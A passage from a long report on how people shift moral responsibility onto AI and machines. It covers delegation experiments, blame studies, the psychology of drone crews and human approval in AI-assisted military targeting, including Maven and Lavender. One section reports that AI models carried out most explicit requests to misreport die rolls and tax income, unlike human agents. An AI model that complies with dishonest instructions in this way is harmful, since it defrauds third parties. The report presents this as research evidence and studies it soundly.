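If we believe the students' own explanations, the AI attracted extra delegators mainly because they thought it would choose well. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Since many more students delegated to the AI, the number who wanted to hand over responsibility, by their own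 account, was similar in both groups, at about 13 for the AI and 12 for the person.

The second experiment gives a reason not to believe them entirely. Hüholt and Szech made the choice real for some participants and hypothetical for others, and asked everyone to rate how good AI is at such decisions. An honest opinion about AI shouldn't depend on whether the donation is real. But among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.63 out of 5 when the choice was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 either way. People also delegated to the AI more often when the choice was real (29.7% against 25.9%), but delegated to a person less often (15.9% against 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into a higher opinion of AI because it justifies avoiding the decision. This is easier to do because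 it is hard to measure how well an AI makes moral choices.

That conclusion seems right, but the effect is small (0.17 standard deviations), and even the higher rating is below the midpoint of the scale. Wishful thinking probably accounts for only some of the delegation. People who delegated also rated their own responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and the difference was larger with the AI. This is weaker evidence, because people who already felt little responsibility may have been more willing to delegate.

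*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which then handled the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and those who did gave significantly less than other participants. Another group could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. Comparing the groups helps separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using any intermediary.

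Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve the AI. That fits buck-passing, since someone who doesn't mind being selfish has no guilt to shift to the AI. People who attributed more of the responsibility for the transfer to the AI were also more likely to use it, though some may have formed that view afterwards to excuse themselves.

### Cheating without having to say so

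People can also use a machine to avoid spelling out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them a cent for each point they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine and instructed it in one of three ways. The results from nearly 600 Americans, which a further experiment closely reproduced, were as follows:

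| How the participant reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who wanted to cheat with written rules had to tell the machine to report, say, a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, they only had to ask for profit and could leave the misreporting to the machine. The last figure may exaggerate the difference, because six of the dial's seven settings counted as at least partly dishonest. But the main results held when the researchers measured how much people inflated their reports instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest.

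When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines for more of it than they asked humans. In a similar experiment about tax, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they told human agents to declare (85.0%). But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

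Professions have relied on subordinates to refuse dangerous or unlawful orders. A nurse can decline to give a dose she thinks is dangerous, and a soldier has a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order. If a machine does whatever its instructions imply, its user loses that protection and has to be more careful about what he asks for. A hospital manager who tells a scheduling agent to maximise the number of patients seen may get a timetable he would have been ashamed to write himself. In Köbis and colleagues' tests, the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions.

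People who supply a machine's training data are further still from its decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used participants' moral choices to train an algorithm and varied how much each person's choices counted. People chose more selfishly when their own data had less influence. This is another example of the problem of many hands, and it could affect doctors whose past decisions are combined with those of thousands of others to train a machine.

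Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to agents in a game where group members must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Perhaps choosing an agent's behaviour in advance helps people stick to a sensible plan when others disappoint them. Hospital staff who set triage rules before an emergency hope for the same benefit.

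### Feeling responsible while supervising

Many professionals will keep the final decision but make it with a machine's help. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 online volunteers to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each emergency had six possible responses, but an AI greyed out the ones it judged unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, four, two or one. They could also reject every option. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did, and participants then rated their responsibility.

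Participants with one option felt much less responsible than the others. The effect was large, since the number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how responsible people felt, but it came entirely from the group with one option. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Although those with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer any more responsible.

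The participants with one option had very little control and were right to think this reduced their responsibility, so it would be unfair to call this buck-passing. The result for two options is more worrying. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer a pseudo-choice, which looks like a decision but gives the person no real chance to prevent harm. If the only alternative is obviously bad, a person may take on responsibility for a choice that the machine has in effect made for her.

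In the same experiment, participants with only one option prevented more crashes than anyone else, because the AI always left the right answer available. This result will tempt designers to remove choices, although reducing the options from six to two did not measurably improve performance.

Feeling responsible may not make people act responsibly, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle. Those who trusted the car more were less likely to intend to stay alert enough to take over, and feeling in control had no significant effect on that intention. The study did not test how people behave in real emergencies on the road. Still, a doctor could sincerely accept responsibility for every diagnosis her system makes and rarely check one.

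### Whom people blame afterwards

An AI is convenient to blame because it can't resent the accusation or lose its job. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) found that people blame an AI more when they think of it as having a mind. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Dong and Bocian (2024), who found that people hold an AI more responsible when they do wrong with it themselves than when others do. They also cite a 2021 study by Feier and colleagues, in which people who delegated a task that turned out badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a human. If that applies outside the laboratory, delegating to an AI protects people from others' anger as well as from guilt.

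Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 online participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. In all four studies, participants held the person more responsible when the other member was an AI. The differences ranged from small (0.24 standard deviations) to fairly large (0.71).

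Participants assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to one working with a colleague, even when they imagined themselves as that person. In one study, they gave themselves 55.6 of 100 points of responsibility when working with an AI and 45.3 when working with a colleague. When they judged an employee called Jo, they gave Jo 64.1 points with an AI and 55.1 with a colleague. In the study that tested it, the seriousness of the mistake did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned.

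Nyilasy and colleagues think the main reason is that people see the human as freer to act. In the study that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants also saw much less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this did not explain the effect. The evidence has clear limits, since the participants had harmed nobody, had nothing to lose by accepting blame, and read only about banks. The researchers also did not register their studies in advance. But the effect appeared every time, and it seriously challenges the idea that people always use AI to escape blame.

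People judging military cases also tend to hold humans responsible for what an AI does. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's story about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Some read that the pilot was human, others that it was an AI. Participants who read about the AI pilot partly excused the humans involved but still held them responsible, and were quite willing to hold the AI responsible too.

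Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a missile at terrorists when a child might die. More than a quarter of respondents were not comfortable morally judging the AI, and about half were not comfortable judging the drone. The rest mostly thought that the pilot and the machines should launch, but they blamed them differently. They more readily saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his decision. So people can excuse a human on grounds that they don't extend to a machine, which is one reason they may not simply blame whichever one made the decision.

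### Why the findings differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers compared different things. Hüholt and Szech asked whether people would sooner hand a decision to an AI or to another person. Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether an AI or a colleague takes more of the blame for a shared mistake. People may well find it easier to hand a decision to an AI than to another person, yet blame the AI less if the decision turns out badly. A doctor might then let a system make a painful choice because she feels less burdened that way, and later discover that the family, and perhaps she herself, thinks she was in charge all along.

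How much responsibility people assign also depends on whether they are judging themselves or someone else. In Nyilasy and colleagues' data, participants felt more responsible when they worked with an AI than with a human colleague, but those with an AI teammate still gave themselves about eight points less responsibility than they gave Jo. This agrees with Dong and Bocian's finding that people are easier on themselves.

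Delegating also differs from working in a team or taking advice. Someone who delegates gives up control over the result, which makes it easier to think of the decision as the machine's. In the bank stories, the human was still at work and could presumably have stepped in. Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, although people have long sought advice partly to share responsibility for it. Experiments such as *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, in which a machine's random advice can change a person's mind, test trust more than blame.

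How much people know about the AI probably also matters. Participants in Karlsruhe knew almost nothing about it, so they could believe whatever suited them. If Hüholt and Szech are right, a hospital could reduce this kind of buck-passing by publishing its system's error rates. That would help less with moral choices, because there is no agreed error rate for deciding which of two children to help.

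### From volunteers to professionals

Nearly all these participants were students or online volunteers, who played for a few dollars or imagined a job they did not have. They had no licence to lose and would never meet the people they affected. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can shift responsibility to machines, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often surgeons or artillery officers do so.

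Professionals may be less likely to shift responsibility to machines, because they train for hard decisions, know more about their tools and have promised to answer for their work. A hospital or an army may also have a record of who delegated what, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. In both of their experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and people who are proud of their work might feel this more strongly.

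But professionals also have more reason to delegate. In the second Karlsruhe experiment, 41.0% of people who found the donation choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. Deciding whether to keep treating a dying child is much harder than choosing between two good charities. Professionals also repeat their decisions for years, and the Zurich players delegated more as they gained experience.

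Few studies examine practitioners. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, criticises earlier work for relying on short encounters and all-or-nothing choices about whom to sacrifice. Soldiers and doctors can often delay, ask for more information or find a compromise, which may make them less eager to hand a decision over. But the study concerns advice, so it is less informative about delegation. Freisinger and Schneider (2024), whose work Hüholt and Szech summarise, asked people about a hypothetical decision to lay off staff. In interviews, the main motive for delegating to AI was relief from responsibility. But participants acting on someone else's behalf were less keen to delegate than those acting for themselves, which is mildly reassuring about professionals, who usually act for others.

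The Zurich experiment also complicates the case for penalties. Practitioners may need larger penalties to keep checking a very accurate machine, but the Zurich players delegated three times as often when they could be punished, because delegating shifted most of the punishment to someone else. A hospital that disciplines doctors for their own mistakes but forgives mistakes they accepted from an AI system would give them the same incentive to delegate. Doctors would have less reason to delegate to protect themselves if the hospital asked the same questions after either kind of mistake, including why the doctor relied on the system and what she did to check it.

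## What drone crews and other remote operators report

Most of the evidence on shifting responsibility comes from volunteers who had little at stake. Crews of armed drones are professionals who kill people through a machine, usually from another continent and in no physical danger. If distance and a screen free people from a sense of responsibility, the effect should show in drone crews.

### The work

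In an American or British crew, a pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, a sensor operator controls the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator helps make sure the crew is watching the right person. Much of the job is watching. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee quotes a British pilot whose crew might follow one man for weeks, until they knew when he ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children.

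In *Distance in War*, Campo (2015) describes how an American crew carries out a strike. The pilot gets details of the target from the unit he is supporting, plans the attack and gets permission to fire. Meanwhile, the sensor operator looks for anyone nearby whom the explosion might hurt. Once the weapon is on its way, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and, if necessary, guides the weapon with a laser. Both watch it hit. Lee estimates that British pilots may fire only once for every five or six times they start the process.

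After a strike, the crew zooms in to check the result and may keep the drone overhead for hours. The British pilot described seeing a dead man's wife and children receive his body. When the shift ends, the crew goes home. In *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies*, an interview with Brookman-Byrne (2020), Lee described an intelligence coordinator who helped to kill two ISIS fighters, drove home in 38 minutes and was soon holding his baby.

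### Why distance might make killing easy

The psychologist Dave Grossman argued that people resist killing most strongly at close range and least at long range. In 2010 three British campaigners applied this idea to drones, describing a "PlayStation mentality" in which operators find it easier to attack because they see blips on a screen instead of human beings.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gave a more careful version of the worry. She argued that a computer interface can become a moral buffer, letting people distance themselves from what they do. The interface can hide the suffering a decision causes, and it can seem to be an authority, so users think of the decision as the computer's. Her medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an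 aid, but tired staff could come to feel that the computer, rather than they themselves, had turned off a patient's life support.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s support the idea that people are more willing to hurt someone when they can't see the suffering. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. According to Cummings, the share who refused rose from 35% when the victim was out of sight to 70% when participants could see him.

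Cummings was thinking largely of missiles fired from 1,000 miles away, whose users see nothing of the people they hit. Drone crews may be even further away, but they see a great deal. Lee calls this the distance paradox. He estimates that a Reaper's camera at full zoom gives its crew about the same view as a First World War pilot had of an enemy aircraft 100 yards away. Blair, a former Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, argue that the distance that matters is cognitive, and that it shrinks as the picture gets sharper and the crew watches for longer.

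### What crews say about killing

Campo, an American air force officer, interviewed more than 100 crew members who had killed people with drones. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions. Many had mixed feelings, typically satisfaction at having protected friendly troops and regret at having taken a life. The share reporting a response rose to 94% when Campo also counted social and cognitive responses, but this figure doesn't measure distress, since it would include a crew member who felt only satisfaction.

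All of Campo's interviewees rejected the comparison with video games. "If I was playing a video game I could hit reset," one said. About 4% disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, and half of them hid this from their colleagues and superiors. Grossman had found almost no cases of people refusing to fire from a long distance, so even this small number counts against his view.

Lee interviewed 66 current and former members of British Reaper squadrons and 24 of their spouses and partners. Nearly all the crew members described a racing heart and a surge of adrenaline before a strike. A sensor operator whom Lee calls Jake once had to choose which of two men to kill, and wondered what right he had to decide which of them would live to have grandchildren. At the other extreme, a former crew member called Ken said he missed the thrill of a successful attack, and his wife agreed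 that he seemed relatively unaffected.

Some of the worst memories come from what crews see after a strike. The Intercept (2021) quotes two people from a book by Wayne Phelps. A sensor operator said his worst day was when he killed a man and then saw the man's son pick up the pieces of his father. An analyst who had watched a target being a normal father every day for six months found it hard when the time came to kill him.

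These interviews refute the claim that crews see only blips, but they do not show that killing by drone is as hard as killing at close range. Campo acknowledges that he had no comparable data on other combatants, and most of his interviewees reported no negative emotions about their first kill.

### Trauma, moral injury and burnout

News reports often confuse three kinds of distress. People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a traumatic event, try to avoid thinking about it, and feel constantly on edge. Moral injury typically involves guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal. Burnout is exhaustion and cynicism about work. A sensor operator who is worn out by night shifts but at peace with every strike may have burnout without moral injury.

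Researchers have measured PTSD most often. Two papers appear to use the same American survey from about 2012, to which 49% of drone crew members replied, but they count cases differently. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) counts people who scored at least 50 out of 85 on a checklist. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) counts people with the combination of symptoms a diagnosis requires. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers only people who had witnessed at least one traumatic event on screen. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) covers British crews.

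| Group | Share with probable PTSD or a high risk of it |
|---|---|
| 670 American crew members, 2010 (checklist score) | 5% |
| 1,094 American crew members, about 2012 (checklist score) | 1.6% |
| 1,084 American crew members, about 2012 (combination of symptoms) | 4.3% |
| 715 American personnel who had witnessed a traumatic event | 6.15% |
| British crews | None |
| American drone operators, from medical records | Under 1% |
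| American troops returning from deployment | 10% to 18% |

Most drone crew members do not have PTSD, and they seem to have it less often than troops who return from war zones. A 2026 review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, says that their rate matches or exceeds that of some combat troops, but the large American surveys do not support such a broad claim. Higher figures can also come from counting everyone with a symptom, not just those with a diagnosis. The Hospitalist, for instance, mentions a study in which 45.7% of drone operators had at least one psychological symptom.

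The most useful comparison for drone pilots is with pilots who fly aboard their aircraft. Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013) reports on research by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who compared all 709 American air force drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft. They found similar rates of 12 mental health outcomes in the two groups after adjusting for other differences. Removing the physical danger to pilots therefore made little measurable difference to these outcomes. But Otto and Webber used medical records, which miss anyone who never sought help, and they did not study sensor operators.

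Moral injury is harder to measure, partly because researchers disagree about what it is. Lee thinks it is most likely when crews cannot stop an atrocity, see something that grievously violates their beliefs, or unintentionally harm someone. One sensor operator watched ISIS behead a prisoner 18 hours after returning from a school trip with a group of children. He had done nothing wrong, but he had no way to help the prisoner.

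*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, August 2026) presents results from about 370 American drone personnel. The events they had witnessed were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as the support they received from colleagues and leaders. Events that involved noncombatants or gave people a sense of responsibility had especially strong effects. Support from leaders mattered mainly for feelings of betrayal.

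These results fit the interviews, but they partly follow from how moral injury was measured. The questionnaire measures whether people have experienced what they regard as moral transgressions, so those who feel responsible for a civilian's death are bound to score higher. The effects were also strongest for distress at what people had witnessed, rather than guilt at what they had done.

### Long hours and dead civilians

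Crews complain mostly about their working conditions. In the survey of 1,094 people, the main sources of stress were understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, and no respondents listed combat as a top source. Those who worked more than 50 hours a week had about twice the odds of high distress and about four times the odds of a high PTSD score, although the second estimate is very uncertain because only 17 people had such a score. In Britain, Phillips and colleagues found that 70% of respondents had psychological symptoms that significantly impaired their functioning. Their most common complaints were about shift patterns and the timing of the work.

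The share of crew members with high distress fell from about 20% to 11% between the two American surveys. Better management may have helped, since over the same period the air force assigned psychologists to drone units and some units made their shifts more predictable. But the researchers had also replaced a paper survey with an online one, so they could not be sure what caused the fall.

Answers about stress at work can understate how much killing matters. Someone will naturally mention the night shift because it comes every week, even if the worst moment of his life was a single strike. People who work longer hours also see more violence on the screen. In the 2019 study of 715 personnel, working at least 51 hours a week predicted PTSD symptoms, and so did seeing the enemy kill bystanders and feeling partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths.

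Working conditions probably cause most of the everyday exhaustion, while harm to civilians probably contributes more to trauma and moral injury. The studies aren't precise enough to separate these effects further. If an air force hired enough people to let every crew rest properly, its crews would probably feel much better, but they would be just as responsible for the people they killed.

### Operators in Ukraine

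Many newer accounts now come from Ukraine, but they are a poor test of killing without risk. The Independent Medical Expert Group's *The Hazards, Risks and Adverse Health Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2020) found that British crews faced no risk of traumatic physical injury. Ukrainian operators, however, often work within reach of the enemy's drones. Nazar Bokhii, interviewed in the BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them*, served in a unit that used the buzzing of its drones to terrify Russian soldiers. He later lost both hands and an eye to a Russian drone.

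A veteran quoted in Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life* (2026) also denied that the work felt like a computer game. He said that flying from his position over houses, ravines and rivers into enemy territory felt as if he had grown wings. He felt physically present, although that is not the same as feeling responsible.

Other operators seem untroubled. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), nine leading pilots said they slept well and regarded their hits as a necessary defence of their country. Reporters met them at a competition, so they are hardly typical. But their calm does not necessarily mean they are morally disengaged. A pilot who believes he is justly defending his home may understand exactly what he has done and have no reason to feel guilty.

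### How far to trust the reports

Chappelle and colleagues note that drone crews have reasons to hide distress, since they may worry about promotion, medical standards and their security clearances. Fewer than 1% of operators have PTSD according to the medical records, while 4.3% reported the symptoms in the anonymous survey. Hiding distress may explain part of the gap, and so may the difference between a questionnaire and a doctor's diagnosis.

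About half of the crews did not reply to that survey. If those who did not reply had PTSD symptoms at three times the rate of those who did, the rate across all crews would be nearly 9%. They might equally have been healthy and too busy to answer. Surveys of serving personnel also miss those who have left, and Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that people with more morally injurious experiences may be more likely to leave.

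Crews also have a reason to emphasise their feelings, because critics have accused them of having none. Campo was a serving officer, and Lee, who had official access to the squadrons, calls himself a cautious advocate of military drones, so both may have heard accounts that present the work as serious. Lee's interviews with partners provide some check on what crews said. Spouses laughed at two of the few crew members who claimed to be unaffected.

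SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the American defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires a study of PTSD, moral injury, burnout and other conditions among drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them. The study may provide better evidence than is now available.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Many drone crew members feel responsible for the people they kill, even though they face no bodily danger themselves. This feeling is weak evidence that they are responsible.

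A Reaper pilot called Johnny was watching over soldiers when a bomb hidden under a puddle blew up their vehicle. Neither his camera nor the soldiers' detectors could have found it. Years of feeling that he had failed them would not mean he was to blame. Distress is even weaker evidence of blame than a feeling of failure. Lee compares drone crews with police officers who investigate online sex crimes and with social media moderators, who may suffer from watching terrible things that other people did.

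Calm is no better as evidence. One experienced Reaper crew member, who had followed the rules of engagement, told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely moved.

The case of Jamie, an intelligence coordinator, falls between these. In 2011 his crew destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives and unintentionally killed four civilians. The crew had acted on the best intelligence available and obtained the required approvals, so Jamie may well not deserve blame. But he helped cause the deaths, and the families could rightly ask him for an explanation. His view, "You never want to forget", suits someone who is answerable for the deaths but not guilty of wrongdoing. Yet none of Lee's interviewees said they would take back a particular strike. They may have been judging their decisions by what they knew at the time, or protecting themselves.

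Crews are responsible because they know what they are doing and have some control over it. They watch the target, so they usually know who is nearby. British pilots can refuse to take a shot, or abort a strike while the missile is in the air if a civilian wanders into its path. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described missions in which someone had directed them to strike but something "did not feel right". They asked more questions and then recommended or demanded a different course of action. All 22 believed they had probably prevented unintended harm. Nobody has checked their stories, but even if only some are true, these crews had real power over who died.

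Drone crews have limited control because they depend on intelligence that other people collect and on commanders who choose the mission. Within those limits, they meet the usual conditions for blame. A doctor who cares for intensive-care patients by video can also meet those conditions if she can see what she needs to and the bedside staff will follow her instructions.

### What AI would take away

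Crews watch, decide and act, and AI could take over any of these tasks. The crew's responsibility would probably change least if software only fired the weapon. A crew that had watched a man for weeks and decided to kill him would still be responsible for his death, as long as they could stop the attack if a child appeared.

Letting software do the watching would change more. Suppose it reviews the video and gives the crew a name, a location and a probability that the man is a fighter. The crew may still have the authority to refuse, but they would have lost much of the knowledge they need to decide when to refuse. They might never learn that the man's children come out to play at that hour. Their camera could still show them his face, but they would be in nearly the same position as someone launching a cruise missile.

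Cummings's moral buffer would then be a more serious danger than it is for today's drone crews. Studies of those crews mostly test whether distance keeps people from grasping what they do. They provide little evidence about her other concern, that people treat a computer as an authority, because people chose the targets in the strikes the studies describe.

*Drones Risk and Moral Injury* points out that if remote killing can injure operators morally, drones do not protect them from risk as fully as supporters suppose. An air force might therefore want machines to do the watching, to spare its crews the sight of grieving families, but crews who see less will also catch fewer mistakes. Shorter tours, predictable shifts and better support from leaders could relieve much of the distress without leaving crews less informed. Partners of British crew members typically thought that two and a half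 to three years was long enough to serve without an extended break.

*Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on autonomous weapons, suggests that service members can fight in good conscience if they trust that their leaders considered the moral issues when designing and deploying the technology. That trust may be reasonable, but operators need some way to tell whether their leaders have earned it. Otherwise they may just be shifting their own responsibility to those leaders.

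Requiring operators to justify their decisions might reduce errors from relying on automation. Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people using a flight simulator made fewer of these errors when they had to justify their performance. An air force could similarly require operators to explain why they accepted a machine's recommendation. But their explanations would be useful only if they had enough time and information to reach a different decision.

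## Human approval without real control: AI in military targeting

Suppose an officer sees a target's location, description and priority on her screen and presses a key to approve the strike. We can tell whether she has decided anything by asking whether she could have discovered a mistake, such as the building being a school, and stopped the strike. If she couldn't have done both, she would have approved it anyway, so her approval puts her name on the record without adding any judgment.

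Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually say that a person makes the final decision. The value of this assurance depends on what that person can know and do in the time available.

### What control requires

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s without defining it precisely. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018. On their account, people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions:

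- **Tracking:** The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The system includes people and procedures as well as machines. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a barracks because enemy soldiers sleep there. If the soldiers leave and refugees move in, a system that tracks his reasons will call off the strike, whether the change is detected by a sensor, noticed by an analyst or reported by phone.

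Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A warship's automatic defences might meet both, if they fire only at incoming missiles and the captain who switches them on knows what else they could hit. An officer who approves every strike may still lack meaningful control if she doesn't understand how the machine chose the targets and has no way to find out that a target is wrong.

American policy uses a looser standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. British policy, set out in 2022, similarly calls for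 "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also requires clear human responsibility for AI systems throughout their life cycle.

Flexibility makes sense because a ship under missile attack must act faster than a planner choosing a bridge to bomb next week. But "appropriate" doesn't specify what an officer must be able to find out before she approves a strike, while tracking and tracing at least begin to. The American directive is also narrower than people often assume. It governs weapons, so it mostly doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to people. Under the directive, an officer who picks coordinates from a machine's list and sends a cruise missile to them counts as a human selecting the target, even if he had no way to check the list.

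### From sensor to signature

Some American targets are fixed sites that planners choose in advance. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that has grown over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers recheck these targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they usually ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images taken at different times. There is much less time to check moving targets.

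The main software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Maven can suggest and rank targets, and help work out which munitions and how much fuel a strike needs. An officer plans the strike by clicking and dragging on a single screen, and Albergotti writes that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

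A person then has to decide whether to go ahead. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes how British doctrine divides this question between two advisers. A legal adviser says whether the strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser says whether the force should carry it out. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a friendly community against the troops. No rule determines whether to carry out such a strike, so the decision needs judgment in the sense used throughout this report.

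By the time someone is asked to approve a target, analysts and programs have reduced years of photographs and reports to a short description, such as "naval facility". The approver can question that description only if she can see how old the evidence is or has time to ask. Summers thinks AI is new because earlier technology informed or carried out human decisions, whereas AI produces a verdict faster than anyone can question it. This exaggerates the change a little, since generals have long approved targets they could not check themselves. But a general could ask the analyst why she thought a building was a barracks, and she had to answer for her work.

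### Trusting the machine

Even an approver who has the authority to refuse may not use it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Their superiors had taught them this automation bias because it would have saved their lives if the computer had been right.

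In the overtrust study discussed earlier, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to not much better than chance.

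The participants were students and online volunteers who could not have known that the robot was guessing. If it had been right 95% of the time, deferring to it would have saved lives. The experiments therefore show only that people who are uncertain and have no independent evidence will follow a machine whether or not it is reliable, not that they trust machines foolishly. Their approval is weak evidence that the machine was right.

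Knowing about AI helps people judge its advice, but perhaps only after a certain point. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, first alone and then with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it did not show what training would do. Still, an army that gives its targeting officers a half-day course on AI should not assume that the course has made them more critical of the AI's advice.

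### Lavender

The best-known account of approval without control concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and Local Call on an Israeli system called Lavender, which rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

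At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. According to Abraham's sources, the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there. Checking that a target was male would reveal the mistake if Lavender had wrongly marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or nickname.

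The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, though, Lavender is a poor example of a responsibility gap. The commanders who accepted a 10% error rate and a 20-second check could foresee that innocent people would die, and they could have required a longer check. The officer who approved a strike also bears some blame if he knew how little he was checking, but he did not design the procedure.

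### The moral crumple zone

In practice, most of the blame may fall on someone like that officer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in an accident involving a complex machine, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its builders.

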